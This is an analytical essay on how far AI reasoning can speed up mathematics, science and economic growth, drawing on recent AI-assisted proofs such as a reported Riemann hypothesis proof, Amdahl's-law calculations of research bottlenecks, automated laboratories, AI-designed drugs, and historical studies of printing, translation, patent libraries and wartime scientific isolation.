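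The forgotten proofs GPT-5 found were still useful, because they let anyone working on one of those ten problems stop, just as new proofs would have. But a search can do this only once for each problem, and only if somebody has already solved it.

In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude produced a clear case of combining, in work on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. It is that every point where the function equals zero, apart from a known set of exceptions, lies on a single vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros are on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

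Anthropic traces the result to three sources. In 1973 Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the spacing of the zeros that depended on the hypothesis being true. Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed how to use them without that assumption. Claude combined their work with a paper Bombieri published in 2000. This is close to Swanson's pattern, except that the sources came from the same branch of mathematics. These experts could have made the connection themselves but had not done so.

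Claude succeeded only after many failures. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself, and its first 650 ideas all failed. Told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, or about 23 million words, which would take a typist at 120 words a minute more than 3,000 hours. Claude also searched 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result, and produced a version of it that a computer could check. A system can discard hundreds of bad mathematical ideas in this way at almost no cost, whereas a hospital could never run 650 failed trials to reach one that worked.

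### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a 41-day timeline, from 6 October to 16 November 2026. Forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s.

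Alpöge's 41-day timeline starts in early October, when another company, OpenAI, published a large batch of AI proofs. One was of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could occur. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts, unusually, had already unpacked the argument by 19 October. Alpöge had been learning tools for the problem since he was a student.

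The proof adapts a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a similar problem about curves over finite number systems. To limit the number of points N on a curve, one builds a polynomial of degree d that equals zero at every one of them, and does so with multiplicity m. This means that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting each one m times, so

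N × m ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m.

A high multiplicity gives a tight limit. This was hard to carry over to the primes because whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear what multiplicity could mean.

Alpöge worked out a simplified setting in which two ideas fitted together, and steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. There, multiplicity could be replaced by a chain of theta lifts, which are an established way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed that studying the primes up to X would need a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for the primes up to one million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

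*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets out how the argument ends.

1. The chains, together with existing tools from several parts of number theory, limit how far a weighted count of primes can rise above its expected value.
2. Any zero to the right of the line would eventually push the count over that limit, so there are none.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line. If none are to its right, none are to its left, and all of them must be on it.

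The hard part is the limit on the count. Mathematicians already understood how to get from such a limit to the hypothesis.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had verified every step.

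### The local smoothing conjecture

A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus sharply at one instant, as light does when passing through a lens. The conjecture is that the average intensity of this focusing over a stretch of time is limited to much less than the intensity possible at the worst instant.

Proving local smoothing also settled other famous problems, including the Kakeya conjecture. This conjecture holds that a shape containing a line segment of length one in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if its volume is zero. Mathematicians already knew that local smoothing implies the Kakeya conjecture, so this result came entirely from combining the new proof with the existing record.

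People had solved special cases. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. According to *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), OpenAI's model took a few days to produce a proof that covers every dimension and depends on a new auxiliary equation the model constructed. The model finished its written proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

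### How much was new

In March 2026 the leading mathematician Terence Tao thought that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. It therefore looks like a combination of existing mathematics on an enormous scale.

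Zador, a neuroscientist, tried to measure this. He divided mathematics into 35 fields and sorted the steps of five Lean proofs among them. The Riemann proof had steps in the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were higher than those for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and for three human proofs, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The comparison is rough. A program sorted the steps largely by file name, and Zador stresses that he is not a mathematician. The Riemann proof is also a 17-million-line first version, which may use fields that a shorter version would not need.

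Breadth of reading probably mattered, since few people know 12 fields well enough to work in all of them. But the tools had been published for years without anyone using them this way. No document contained the idea of replacing multiplicity with a chain of √X lifts, so the proof also needed reasoning beyond the record.

That kind of reasoning is easier to isolate in a smaller result from May 2026. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. A general-purpose OpenAI model disproved this by applying algebraic number theory to geometry. It kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step, whereas the natural way to apply the theory leads back to Erdős's old construction. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Will Sawin thinks it wasn't obvious to any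 human why the model's approach would work.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model's idea is new or recalled, because the model may reproduce an argument from its training text without any trace of the source. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a complaint by a mathematician, describes a passage in an OpenAI manuscript that closely resembles a ten-year-old paper the manuscript does not cite. The mathematician gave up checking on the second page and expects more cases. Until someone checks these manuscripts against the literature, some of what looks like new reasoning may be recalled from earlier work.

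How much the human contributed is also uncertain. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, suspects that Alpöge's success reflects both skill in directing AI systems and access to better models and more computing power. The August result needed almost no mathematical guidance, while the November one began with an analogy that Alpöge found. Nobody has tested how much expertise matters by giving people with different amounts of it the same model and computing budget.

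People now need much longer to understand some of these proofs than the machines took to find them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to study them. AI can also speed up this work. The October batch included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, which number theorists had tried to show for decades. Within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the Oxford mathematician Ben Green had found a much simpler version by discussing the proof with an OpenAI model. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, then used two companies' models to shorten it to three pages of mostly classical mathematics.

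## What reading cannot supply

A digital mind can do mathematics entirely on a computer, because a proof contains everything needed to check it. Most other work depends partly on things that were never recorded. Skilled people know how to do things that nobody has written down, much useful knowledge applies only to a particular place and time, and many facts are unknown because nobody has made the necessary observations.

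### Skill that nobody wrote down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge". In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he pointed out that people can recognise a friend's face among a thousand others but cannot explain how. In an earlier book he worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright: for a given tilt, the radius of the curve must increase with the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and nobody could learn to ride by studying it.

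The sociologist Harry Collins found the same problem in physics, in *The TEA Set* (1974). A Canadian defence laboratory had built a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, and other groups tried to copy it. None of the groups Collins studied succeeded using published papers alone. Every group that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

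Some laboratories held information back from their competitors, but often the builders did not know which details mattered. Collins later described one electrical lead in the laser that had to be short. Visitors who copied the layout of a working model got this right without anyone mentioning it. A reader with a better grasp of electronics might have worked it out, since a long lead slows the pulse of current, but would still have had to pick the lead out from all the other details the papers omitted.

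Machines have since learned to recognise faces, Polanyi's own example of a skill people cannot fully explain. A neural network learns this from labelled photographs, without anyone stating a rule. So a machine can learn a skill that nobody has put into words, but the skill must be recorded in some form, such as images or measurements of movement, and few laboratories record how their technicians use their hands.

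Scientific judgement is harder to record. DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that experimenters have to decide whether an instrument is behaving normally, whether a specimen is typical and whether an odd result deserves a second look. They learn this by working with instruments for a long time and seeing runs fail. Journals publish few failures, so a mind that had read every paper would know mostly about experiments that worked.

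Robots can acquire some unwritten skills by practice. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a robot that first learned from human demonstrations how to do tasks such as making espresso. It then improved through people's corrections while it worked and through its own attempts. This training more than doubled its rate of work on some of the hardest tasks. Practice happens in real time, so a faster processor shortens it very little. But engineers can copy the finished skill to every robot of the same design, whereas each laboratory in Collins's study needed its own contact with experienced people.

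A whole brain emulation of a laser builder would already have the builder's skill, but to use it, the emulation would need a robot body it could control as well as the builder controlled their hands.

### Knowledge of particular times and places

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy depends on. He meant facts that matter briefly and locally. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing which houses have just come up for sale. Such facts change constantly, and official statistics lose them by adding together things that differ in place, quality and timing.

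Hayek concluded that the people who have this knowledge should make the decisions, and that they could learn what they needed to know about everyone else from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers then use less tin, although most have never heard of the mine.

Computers have made such facts much easier to collect. Ships broadcast their positions, shops record every sale, and a language model can read a firm's files in seconds. More than a billion people also use AI, and they tell it about broken machines, suppliers' quotes and plans to move house, much of which was never in a database.

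The amounts involved are still awkward. Suppose that a billion users each typed for ten minutes a day at a skilled typist's 10 bits a second. Their messages would carry

10^9 people × 600 seconds × 10 bits per second = 6 × 10^12 bits a day.

That is slightly more than all the parameters of DeepSeek V4-Pro can hold, even by the higher estimate of their capacity. Training could store at most about a day's worth, and much of it would be out of date before training finished. A digital mind would need live access to the records to look these facts up as it needed them.

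Access is limited because competing firms own the records and the conversations are divided among several AI companies. A builder who asks a chatbot about a supplier's quote does not expect it to pass the figure to a rival.

People also have reasons to mislead a planner. A factory manager who expects a central office to cut every request will ask for more steel than the factory needs. If the factory has to pay for the steel, it loses money when the manager exaggerates. Better sensors can expose some of these exaggerations, but they cannot measure what a person would accept in exchange for something else. Often the person does not know either. Tenants may not know how much rent would make them move until the landlord raises it.

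The spread of AI would also give a planner more to track, because every decision by an AI agent changes the circumstances that other agents face. Genewein and colleagues consider both central control and markets as ways to organise large groups of these agents, and expect the better choice to depend on the situation. Copies of one system could communicate so quickly that central control might work better than it does for people, and an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Alternatively, the agents could trade through auctions and prices.

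Sensors and AI therefore weaken Hayek's argument about the volume of knowledge much more than his argument about people's reasons for revealing it. A digital mind can also avoid the need for disclosure by working locally. For example, an assistant on the shipper's own computer can use what the shipper knows without sending it anywhere, which is close to the arrangement Hayek recommended.

### Facts nobody has observed

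A model cannot read the result of a measurement nobody has made, and often cannot infer it. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, which has plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

Amdahl's law shows how much waiting for observations limits research. Suppose that thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time T, and that the rest goes on work such as growing cells, making compounds and following patients. If only the thinking becomes s times faster, the project takes

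T × ((1 − p) + p/s),

so the overall speed-up is

1/((1 − p) + p/s).

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same law to work that people do with AI. In a ten-year drug programme with p = 0.6 and s = 10,000, the six years of thinking shrink to about five hours, but the other four years remain, so the programme is only 2.5 times faster. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold speedup in thinking, which cuts the programme to 4.6 years. A further thousandfold speedup saves only about seven more months.

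| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.73 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |

The value of 0.73 comes from Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They asked eight senior biomedical researchers how long each stage of a past project had taken. The average project lasted 72 months, and 52 of those months were spent on everything except carrying out the experiments.

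That probably overstates the share of thinking, because the 52 months include ethics approval and publication. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, and another in which reviewers spent about six hours on each round. Most of the 17 weeks was waiting, which a faster reader would not shorten unless journals let machines do the reviewing.

The share also varies greatly between fields. It is close to 1 in the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps of each other. Mathematicians keep a public table of the best answers for 126 versions of the problem. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, affecting 80 of the 126. He does not claim that AI caused the increase, since older reports are incomplete, but the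 increase came as AI systems that search for such answers arrived. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect progress to speed up most where reasoning or simulation is enough, and much less in drug development and high-energy physics.

The formula leaves out how a laboratory spends its money. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, assumes that a laboratory can move its budget to whatever is slowing its research. Machines and other non-labour costs make up about a third of research spending. If that third became infinitely productive, the simple formula would give a speed-up of 1.5. The laboratory could then spend the money it saved on the remaining work, which would multiply the speed by another 1.5, for a total of 2.25.

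Jones finds that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. If infinitely capable AI did all the work machines already do and a quarter of the tasks people now perform, research would go 4 times faster. If it did nine tenths of those tasks, research would go 225 times faster. These results depend on how badly one slow task holds up the rest, which Jones sets at the value estimated for a typical scientific field. They also assume that more money always buys faster work. That is reasonable for making compounds, but no budget can make a three-year observation of patients take one year.

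### Automated laboratories

A laboratory can also speed up the experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues divide a project into thinking, physical work that machines could speed up, and biological waiting that machines could not shorten. In their example, a 36-month project has 24 months of thinking, 9 of physical work and 3 of waiting.

| What speeds up | Calculation (months) | Total (months) | Overall speed-up |
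|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 + 9 + 3 | 36 | 1 |
| Physical work, 25 times | 24 + 9/25 + 3 | 27.4 | 1.3 |
| Thinking, 100 times | 24/100 + 9 + 3 | 12.2 | 3 |
| Both | 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 | 3.6 | 10 |

In the last case, waiting takes up 83% of the time, so the project would take at least three months even with infinitely fast thinking and robots.

The factor of 25 comes from the better results of automated laboratories, in which software plans the experiments and robots carry them out. One chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days. A person would need about half a day for each experiment, so the same work would take 43 times as long. Other gains were much smaller. A robotic system made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. A protein-engineering project still took six months, compared with the usual six to twelve, partly because samples had to travel between sites. Its developers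 think that continuous operation could reduce this to one or two weeks.

These systems save time mainly by working around the clock on many samples at once, but the cells in each sample grow no faster. When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, a project that needs n rounds of an experiment lasting time L will take at least n × L. Ten rounds of a three-month animal study take at least two and a half years, no matter how many robots the laboratory owns.

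Seven of the eight researchers thought that 25 times was too high for carrying out experiments. People who have used automated laboratories report that faults are hard to fix remotely and that the laboratories are poorly suited to exploratory work, in which the plan keeps changing. DeBardeleben expects them to help most where specimens, instruments and procedures can be standardised, and less in fields that depend on unique observations, field campaigns or very large facilities.

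### How much evidence a better reasoner needs

So far the calculation has assumed that a project needs the same experiments however good the thinking is. A better reasoner might need fewer. If it could manage with a fraction k of the original physical work and waiting, the speed-up would be

1/(k × (1 − p) + p/s).

With k = 1, the ten-year drug programme takes four years, as originally calculated. It takes one year with k = 0.25 and about two weeks with k = 0.01. People who disagree about p often disagree mainly about k, because each experiment that thinking can replace turns physical work into thinking.

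Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, argued for a very small k in *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, Earth has an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries a message. The message is about half a megabyte, smaller than one photograph from a modern phone. People have ten years to think about it before the next one arrives, and from a handful of such messages they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. The people on Earth represent an AI, and the slow, rather unintelligent aliens who send the messages represent us.

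The argument has a sound mathematical basis. At best, one bit of evidence rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, so 30 bits could single out one hypothesis in a billion. A reasoner who ruled out only a quarter with each bit would need 73 bits. Yudkowsky thinks people are far less efficient than even this, and that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

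Considering a theory is much easier than confirming it, though. Near the Earth, general relativity changes the apple's motion by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. The superintelligence would need better instruments or other people's measurements. The video also would not help it learn whether a new compound damages the liver. Yudkowsky accepts that data unconnected with a question cannot help answer it. In principle, a mind that knew the laws of physics could calculate the compound's effects, but doing so for a whole body is far beyond any existing computer.

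AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, gives Yudkowsky's view some support. It takes minutes or hours, where an experiment could take months or years, so calculation has replaced most of the physical work for many proteins. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that people had measured over several decades. Jones also observes that a huge gain on this one task has done little by itself to speed up drug design as a whole.

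Amodei's position lies between Yudkowsky's and the view that the experiments are fixed. He lists limits on the returns to intelligence, including the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics. He expects these to hold AI back at first, and AI to then find ways around many of them. It might, for instance, invent a test on cells to replace a slow test on animals.

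Amodei's main evidence is that a few methods drive much of the progress in biology, and that scientists could often have found them earlier. Researchers had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and too many of them would have to succeed the first time.

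If p = 0.6, k would have to be 0.25 for a single project to go ten times faster and 0.125 for it to go twenty times faster. Amodei's estimate is for progress across a whole field, which could also come from running more projects at once, so it does not require every project to speed up that much.

Amodei also argues that better drugs could shorten clinical trials, because many trials are large only because the drugs barely work. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of a drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Recruiting for a smaller trial takes less time, although doctors still have to follow each patient for as long as the disease requires. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks about two would have been enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a key US approval meeting took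 place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to give 15 days' public notice.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

The early evidence from AI-designed drugs fits the simple formula better than it fits a very small k. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that one company used AI to find a candidate drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 18 months instead of the usual five to six years. If the remaining work took six years, the whole programme would shrink from about eleven and a half years to seven and a half, a speed-up of about 1.5 times.

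The drug, now called rentosertib, comes from Insilico Medicine, which chose it in early 2021. Its mid-stage trial results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. In the trial, 71 patients took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. At the highest dose, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the drug still needed a larger trial. By the time these results were published, testing had taken more than twice as long as finding the drug.

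Clinical trials suggest that AI can reduce failures in safety tests more than failures in tests of whether a drug works. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed the first stage, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. In the second stage, which tests whether a drug helps patients, about 40% succeeded, much the same as for other drugs. Very few had reached that stage, and newer systems may do better. But while a chemist can design a molecule to avoid many known kinds of harm, it may be that nobody yet knows whether blocking a particular protein helps people with a disease.

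### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues describe a possible limit on the thinking itself, which they call the abstraction barrier and credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. The hypothesis is that systems trained mainly on human writing can combine human concepts very well but may be unable to form new ones from raw data. They think a modern model trained on as much text as today's models get, but all of it written before Isaac Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

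Nobody can run this experiment at full scale, because far too little text survives from before Newton. Even in the 1960s, by Licklider's estimate, the world's libraries contained only about 25 trillion tokens, less than V4-Pro's training set. The comparison is also a little unfair, because no single person got from pre-Newtonian physics to general relativity either, and physicists made many new measurements along the way.

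Some evidence is consistent with the barrier. DeBardeleben cites an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system added ideas to a map of linked concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the new concepts no longer took the map further from its starting point, although the system kept finding new links. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also consistent with the barrier because, as far as mathematicians can tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics.

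AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, is a counterexample to a strict version of the barrier. It learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from it that did not appear in human play, and four grandmasters got better at solving chess positions after studying examples of these concepts. A machine can therefore form new and useful concepts, at least in chess, where it can test an idea millions of times a day and the rules immediately determine the winner.

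Outside such games, a system would have to test a new concept against the physical world. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Embodied Bottleneck", because the speed of chemical reactions, heavy machinery and living things limits how fast the tests can run. To overcome the abstraction barrier, they propose letting AI systems learn directly from sensors and from acting in the world. Robots that learn by practice already do some of this, but so far mostly on tasks that people have chosen and can do themselves. If the proposal works, the speed of physical processes will partly limit how fast the systems learn new concepts, however fast they can read.

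## How earlier gains in access to knowledge changed economies

Several societies have gained or lost access to recorded knowledge quickly enough for economists to measure the effects. The main difficulty is that rich, well-run places buy more books, so books and growth may be linked only because prosperous people can afford to read. The best studies therefore compare similar places or people that differed in what they could read.

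### Printing and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg developed printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 printers had set up presses in about 205 European cities, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) compared the growth of these cities with that of others over the next century. Few records of city incomes exist for the period, so Dittmar used population as a sign of prosperity, since people tended to move to cities with good wages and opportunities.

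Cities that adopted printing grew no faster than similar cities without it between 1400 and 1500, but grew at least 20 percentage points more between 1500 and 1600. To test whether printers had picked cities that were already about to grow, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. Good type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which was a trade secret. Most early printers had been apprentices of Gutenberg or his partners, or had learned from former apprentices, and they spread outwards from Mainz. A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to get a press for reasons unrelated to its prospects. When Dittmar used only the differences in adoption explained by distance from Mainz, the advantage rose to 78 percentage points. Distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg had no such effect.

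The higher figure is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 215 percentage points. An advantage of 20 to 78 points over a century works out to only 0.2% to 0.6% a year.

Most of the gain went to ports. Ports with presses had a very large advantage, although Dittmar's comparison included only 16 of them. Inland cities with presses had a small advantage that could be due to chance. Printers sold hundreds of different arithmetic books and merchants' manuals, which taught readers to convert currencies, calculate interest and keep accounts. Ports probably gained the most because their traders had the most use for these skills. In a follow-up study, Dittmar and Seabold linked city growth to the printing of business education books in particular.

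Books probably did less to spread industrial techniques, which usually travelled with skilled workers. Even the method of casting type did not appear in a printed manual until 1540, about ninety years after Gutenberg developed it.

City growth may overstate how much printing benefited Europe as a whole. More people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants, which could shrink the places those migrants left. Dittmar found no sign that presses slowed the growth of cities without them, but economists have not detected any effect of printing on national productivity or income.

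### Subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*

Cheap books may matter most to a small group of readers. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015) tested this in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, using a list of more than 7,000 subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* for a sample of 193 French cities. They describe this eighteenth-century reference work as the most important collection of scientific and technical knowledge of its time. They measured each city's "knowledge elite" by the number of subscribers relative to its population.

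Once French industrialisation began, cities with more subscribers per head grew faster. They also did better on other measures of development, such as disposable income, industrial activity and the height of soldiers, which reflects childhood nutrition. More literate cities were more developed to begin with, but literacy did not predict how fast they grew. Squicciarini and Voigtländer also combined British patents with a survey of French firms from the 1840s, and found that a larger knowledge elite raised productivity in industries with innovative technology.

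The study is better evidence about readers than about the *Encyclopédie*, because people chose to subscribe, and a city with many educated people interested in science might have industrialised just as fast without the book. The study does suggest that a general ability to read was not enough to speed up growth.

### Translation in Meiji Japan

In 1870 most people in the world could not read about industrial technology in their own language. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages and found that 84% were in English, French, German or Italian (*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, 2025). There were 71 in Arabic and not many more in Japanese.

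Japan's government decided to have foreign technical works translated, but Japanese had no words for things like railways and telegraphs. Translators had to invent words and agree on them. In 1866, for example, Fukuzawa Yukichi combined the characters for "electric" and "message" to make *denshin*, or telegraph. English–Japanese dictionaries of 1862 and 1871 helped standardise the new vocabulary, and the number of new Japanese words rose from about 100 a year to more than 1,000. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, because rivals could paraphrase them and sell the result. At least 74% of the translators that Juhász and colleagues could identify were government employees.

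Japan's national library has 706 technical books in Japanese from before 1880 and 2,823 from before 1890. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books. Manufactured goods made up around a quarter of Japan's exports from 1868 to 1883, with no upward trend, but their share then rose to about 60% by 1896.

To find out whether the books contributed to this, Juhász and colleagues estimated how useful British inventions were to each industry. They compared the vocabulary of English technical manuals for the industry with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852, giving more weight to distinctive words. If word j has weight p_j in the patents and m_j in the manuals, the industry's score is

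Σ p_j m_j / (√(Σ p_j²) × √(Σ m_j²)).

The score is 1 if both use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. Textile yarn scored 0.146, the highest of any industry, while charcoal scored less than 0.01. The score does not depend on which books Japan translated, so it cannot be high just because officials favoured industries they expected to do well.

Between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, Japanese industries with higher scores grew faster. A score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an industry and the average) was associated with exports growing 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growing 1.2 points faster. In countries with few technical books in their own languages, exports from high-scoring industries grew more slowly than other exports. In countries where people spoke one of the four main technical languages, the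 score made almost no difference. Among Japanese industries, the score accounts for only about 11% of the variation in export growth.

The timing supports the argument about books. From 1875 to 1880, high-scoring industries in Japan did worse than others, as they did elsewhere in Asia. The pattern reversed around 1890, and the reversal was clear by 1895, 37 years after Japan opened to trade and 27 years after the Meiji Restoration, the change of government that began the main reforms.

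But Japan was also training people to use the books. By 1890, 91% of boys and 72% of girls were enrolled in elementary school, whose curriculum gave at least 40% of class time to scientific subjects. The government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who supplied about 9,500 person-years of training. One purchasing agent wrote that Japan needed to bring back "a live machine", meaning an instructor, as well as "a dead machine". Many of these instructors taught from British manuals, so the industries that could learn most from British books could also learn most from British teachers. Hiring peaked by 1875, well before exports took off, which makes it less likely that the teachers alone caused the export growth. But their students may have needed some years before they could run factories.

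China later had a similar programme with a much worse result. It had about 1,000 technical books in Chinese in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but income per person was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950, and growth did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame two political campaigns that badly disrupted the economy, the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. They conclude that technical books in a country's own language were necessary for industrialisation but not sufficient. One success and one failure are weak evidence that the books were necessary, but China's case does show that they were not sufficient.

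### Patent libraries in the United States

The US patent libraries are a simpler case, because their users could already read the documents and many were inventors. A patent has to describe how the invention works, but before the internet the public could search the full range of patents only at the patent office near Washington or in certain libraries. There were 20 of these libraries in 1975, when the patent office began to add more, and by 1997 every state had one.

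Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared the areas around 45 new patent libraries with those around 267 libraries in the same states that held other government documents but no patent collection. Patenting had followed similar trends in both groups before the openings. In the five years after a patent library opened, inventors within 15 miles filed an extra 3.2 successful patent applications a year per 100,000 residents, an increase of 18%. Other versions of the comparison gave increases of 8% to 20%. The increase was smaller between 15 and 50 miles away and could be due to chance, and there was none beyond 50 miles. Surveys in 1997 and 2002 found that the typical user travelled between 11 and 20 miles to a patent library.

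Inventors seem to have learned from the patents they read. Most of the increase came from patents containing words that were new to the area but already used elsewhere in the country. The effect was strongest in chemistry, where patents give especially precise information. Later patents cited the new ones about as often as they cited earlier ones, so the libraries had not simply encouraged people to patent trivial ideas.

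Libraries had to apply to join the programme, and some may have applied because local inventors were becoming more active. To check this, Furman and colleagues compared areas that had just received a patent library with areas that got one later, and still found an increase of about 13%. The main estimate has a wide margin of error, from 0.3 to 6.1 extra patents per 100,000 people. In an earlier version of the paper, Furman and colleagues also linked the libraries to new businesses and jobs.

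In the same version, they found that the advantage disappeared after the internet arrived, as one would expect once inventors everywhere could read patents at home. Because the method compares one area with another, it cannot measure how much the internet raised invention across the whole country.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

The First World War reduced scientists' access to each other's work. From 1914, scientists in the Allied countries and in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers received each other's journals late and stopped meeting at conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies, and the separation lasted until 1926.

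Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied papers in 160 leading journals. After the First World War began in 1914, the share of citations that went to recent work from the opposing side fell by about 85%, relative to citations of work from home. Scientists still cited the other side's pre-war papers about as often, so the drop probably happened because they had not seen the newer work rather than because they refused to cite it.

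Some fields depended on foreign research much more than others. American biochemists, for instance, had relied heavily on leading work from the other side, while American biologists had relied more on work from home. The results imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who lost access to research they relied on also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

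The very best research mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers suffered losses at least twice as large as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half. This is partly because the more productive scientists had more output to lose, but Iaria and colleagues also think that better scientists make more use of leading research.

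War could have reduced output in other ways, for example by killing scientists or diverting them to weapons work. Iaria and colleagues checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that the scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at an unusual rate. The results also held when the researchers left out chemists, the group most involved in developing weapons. But the war interrupted conversations as well as the supply of journals, and the study cannot show how much of the loss came from each.

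### How long the gains took

Most of these gains depended on skills or opportunities that people already had, and they came fastest where least was missing.

| Change in access | Main result | Time for the effect to appear | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing presses, 1450–1500 (Dittmar) | City growth higher by 20 to 78 percentage points | Up to a century | Ports |
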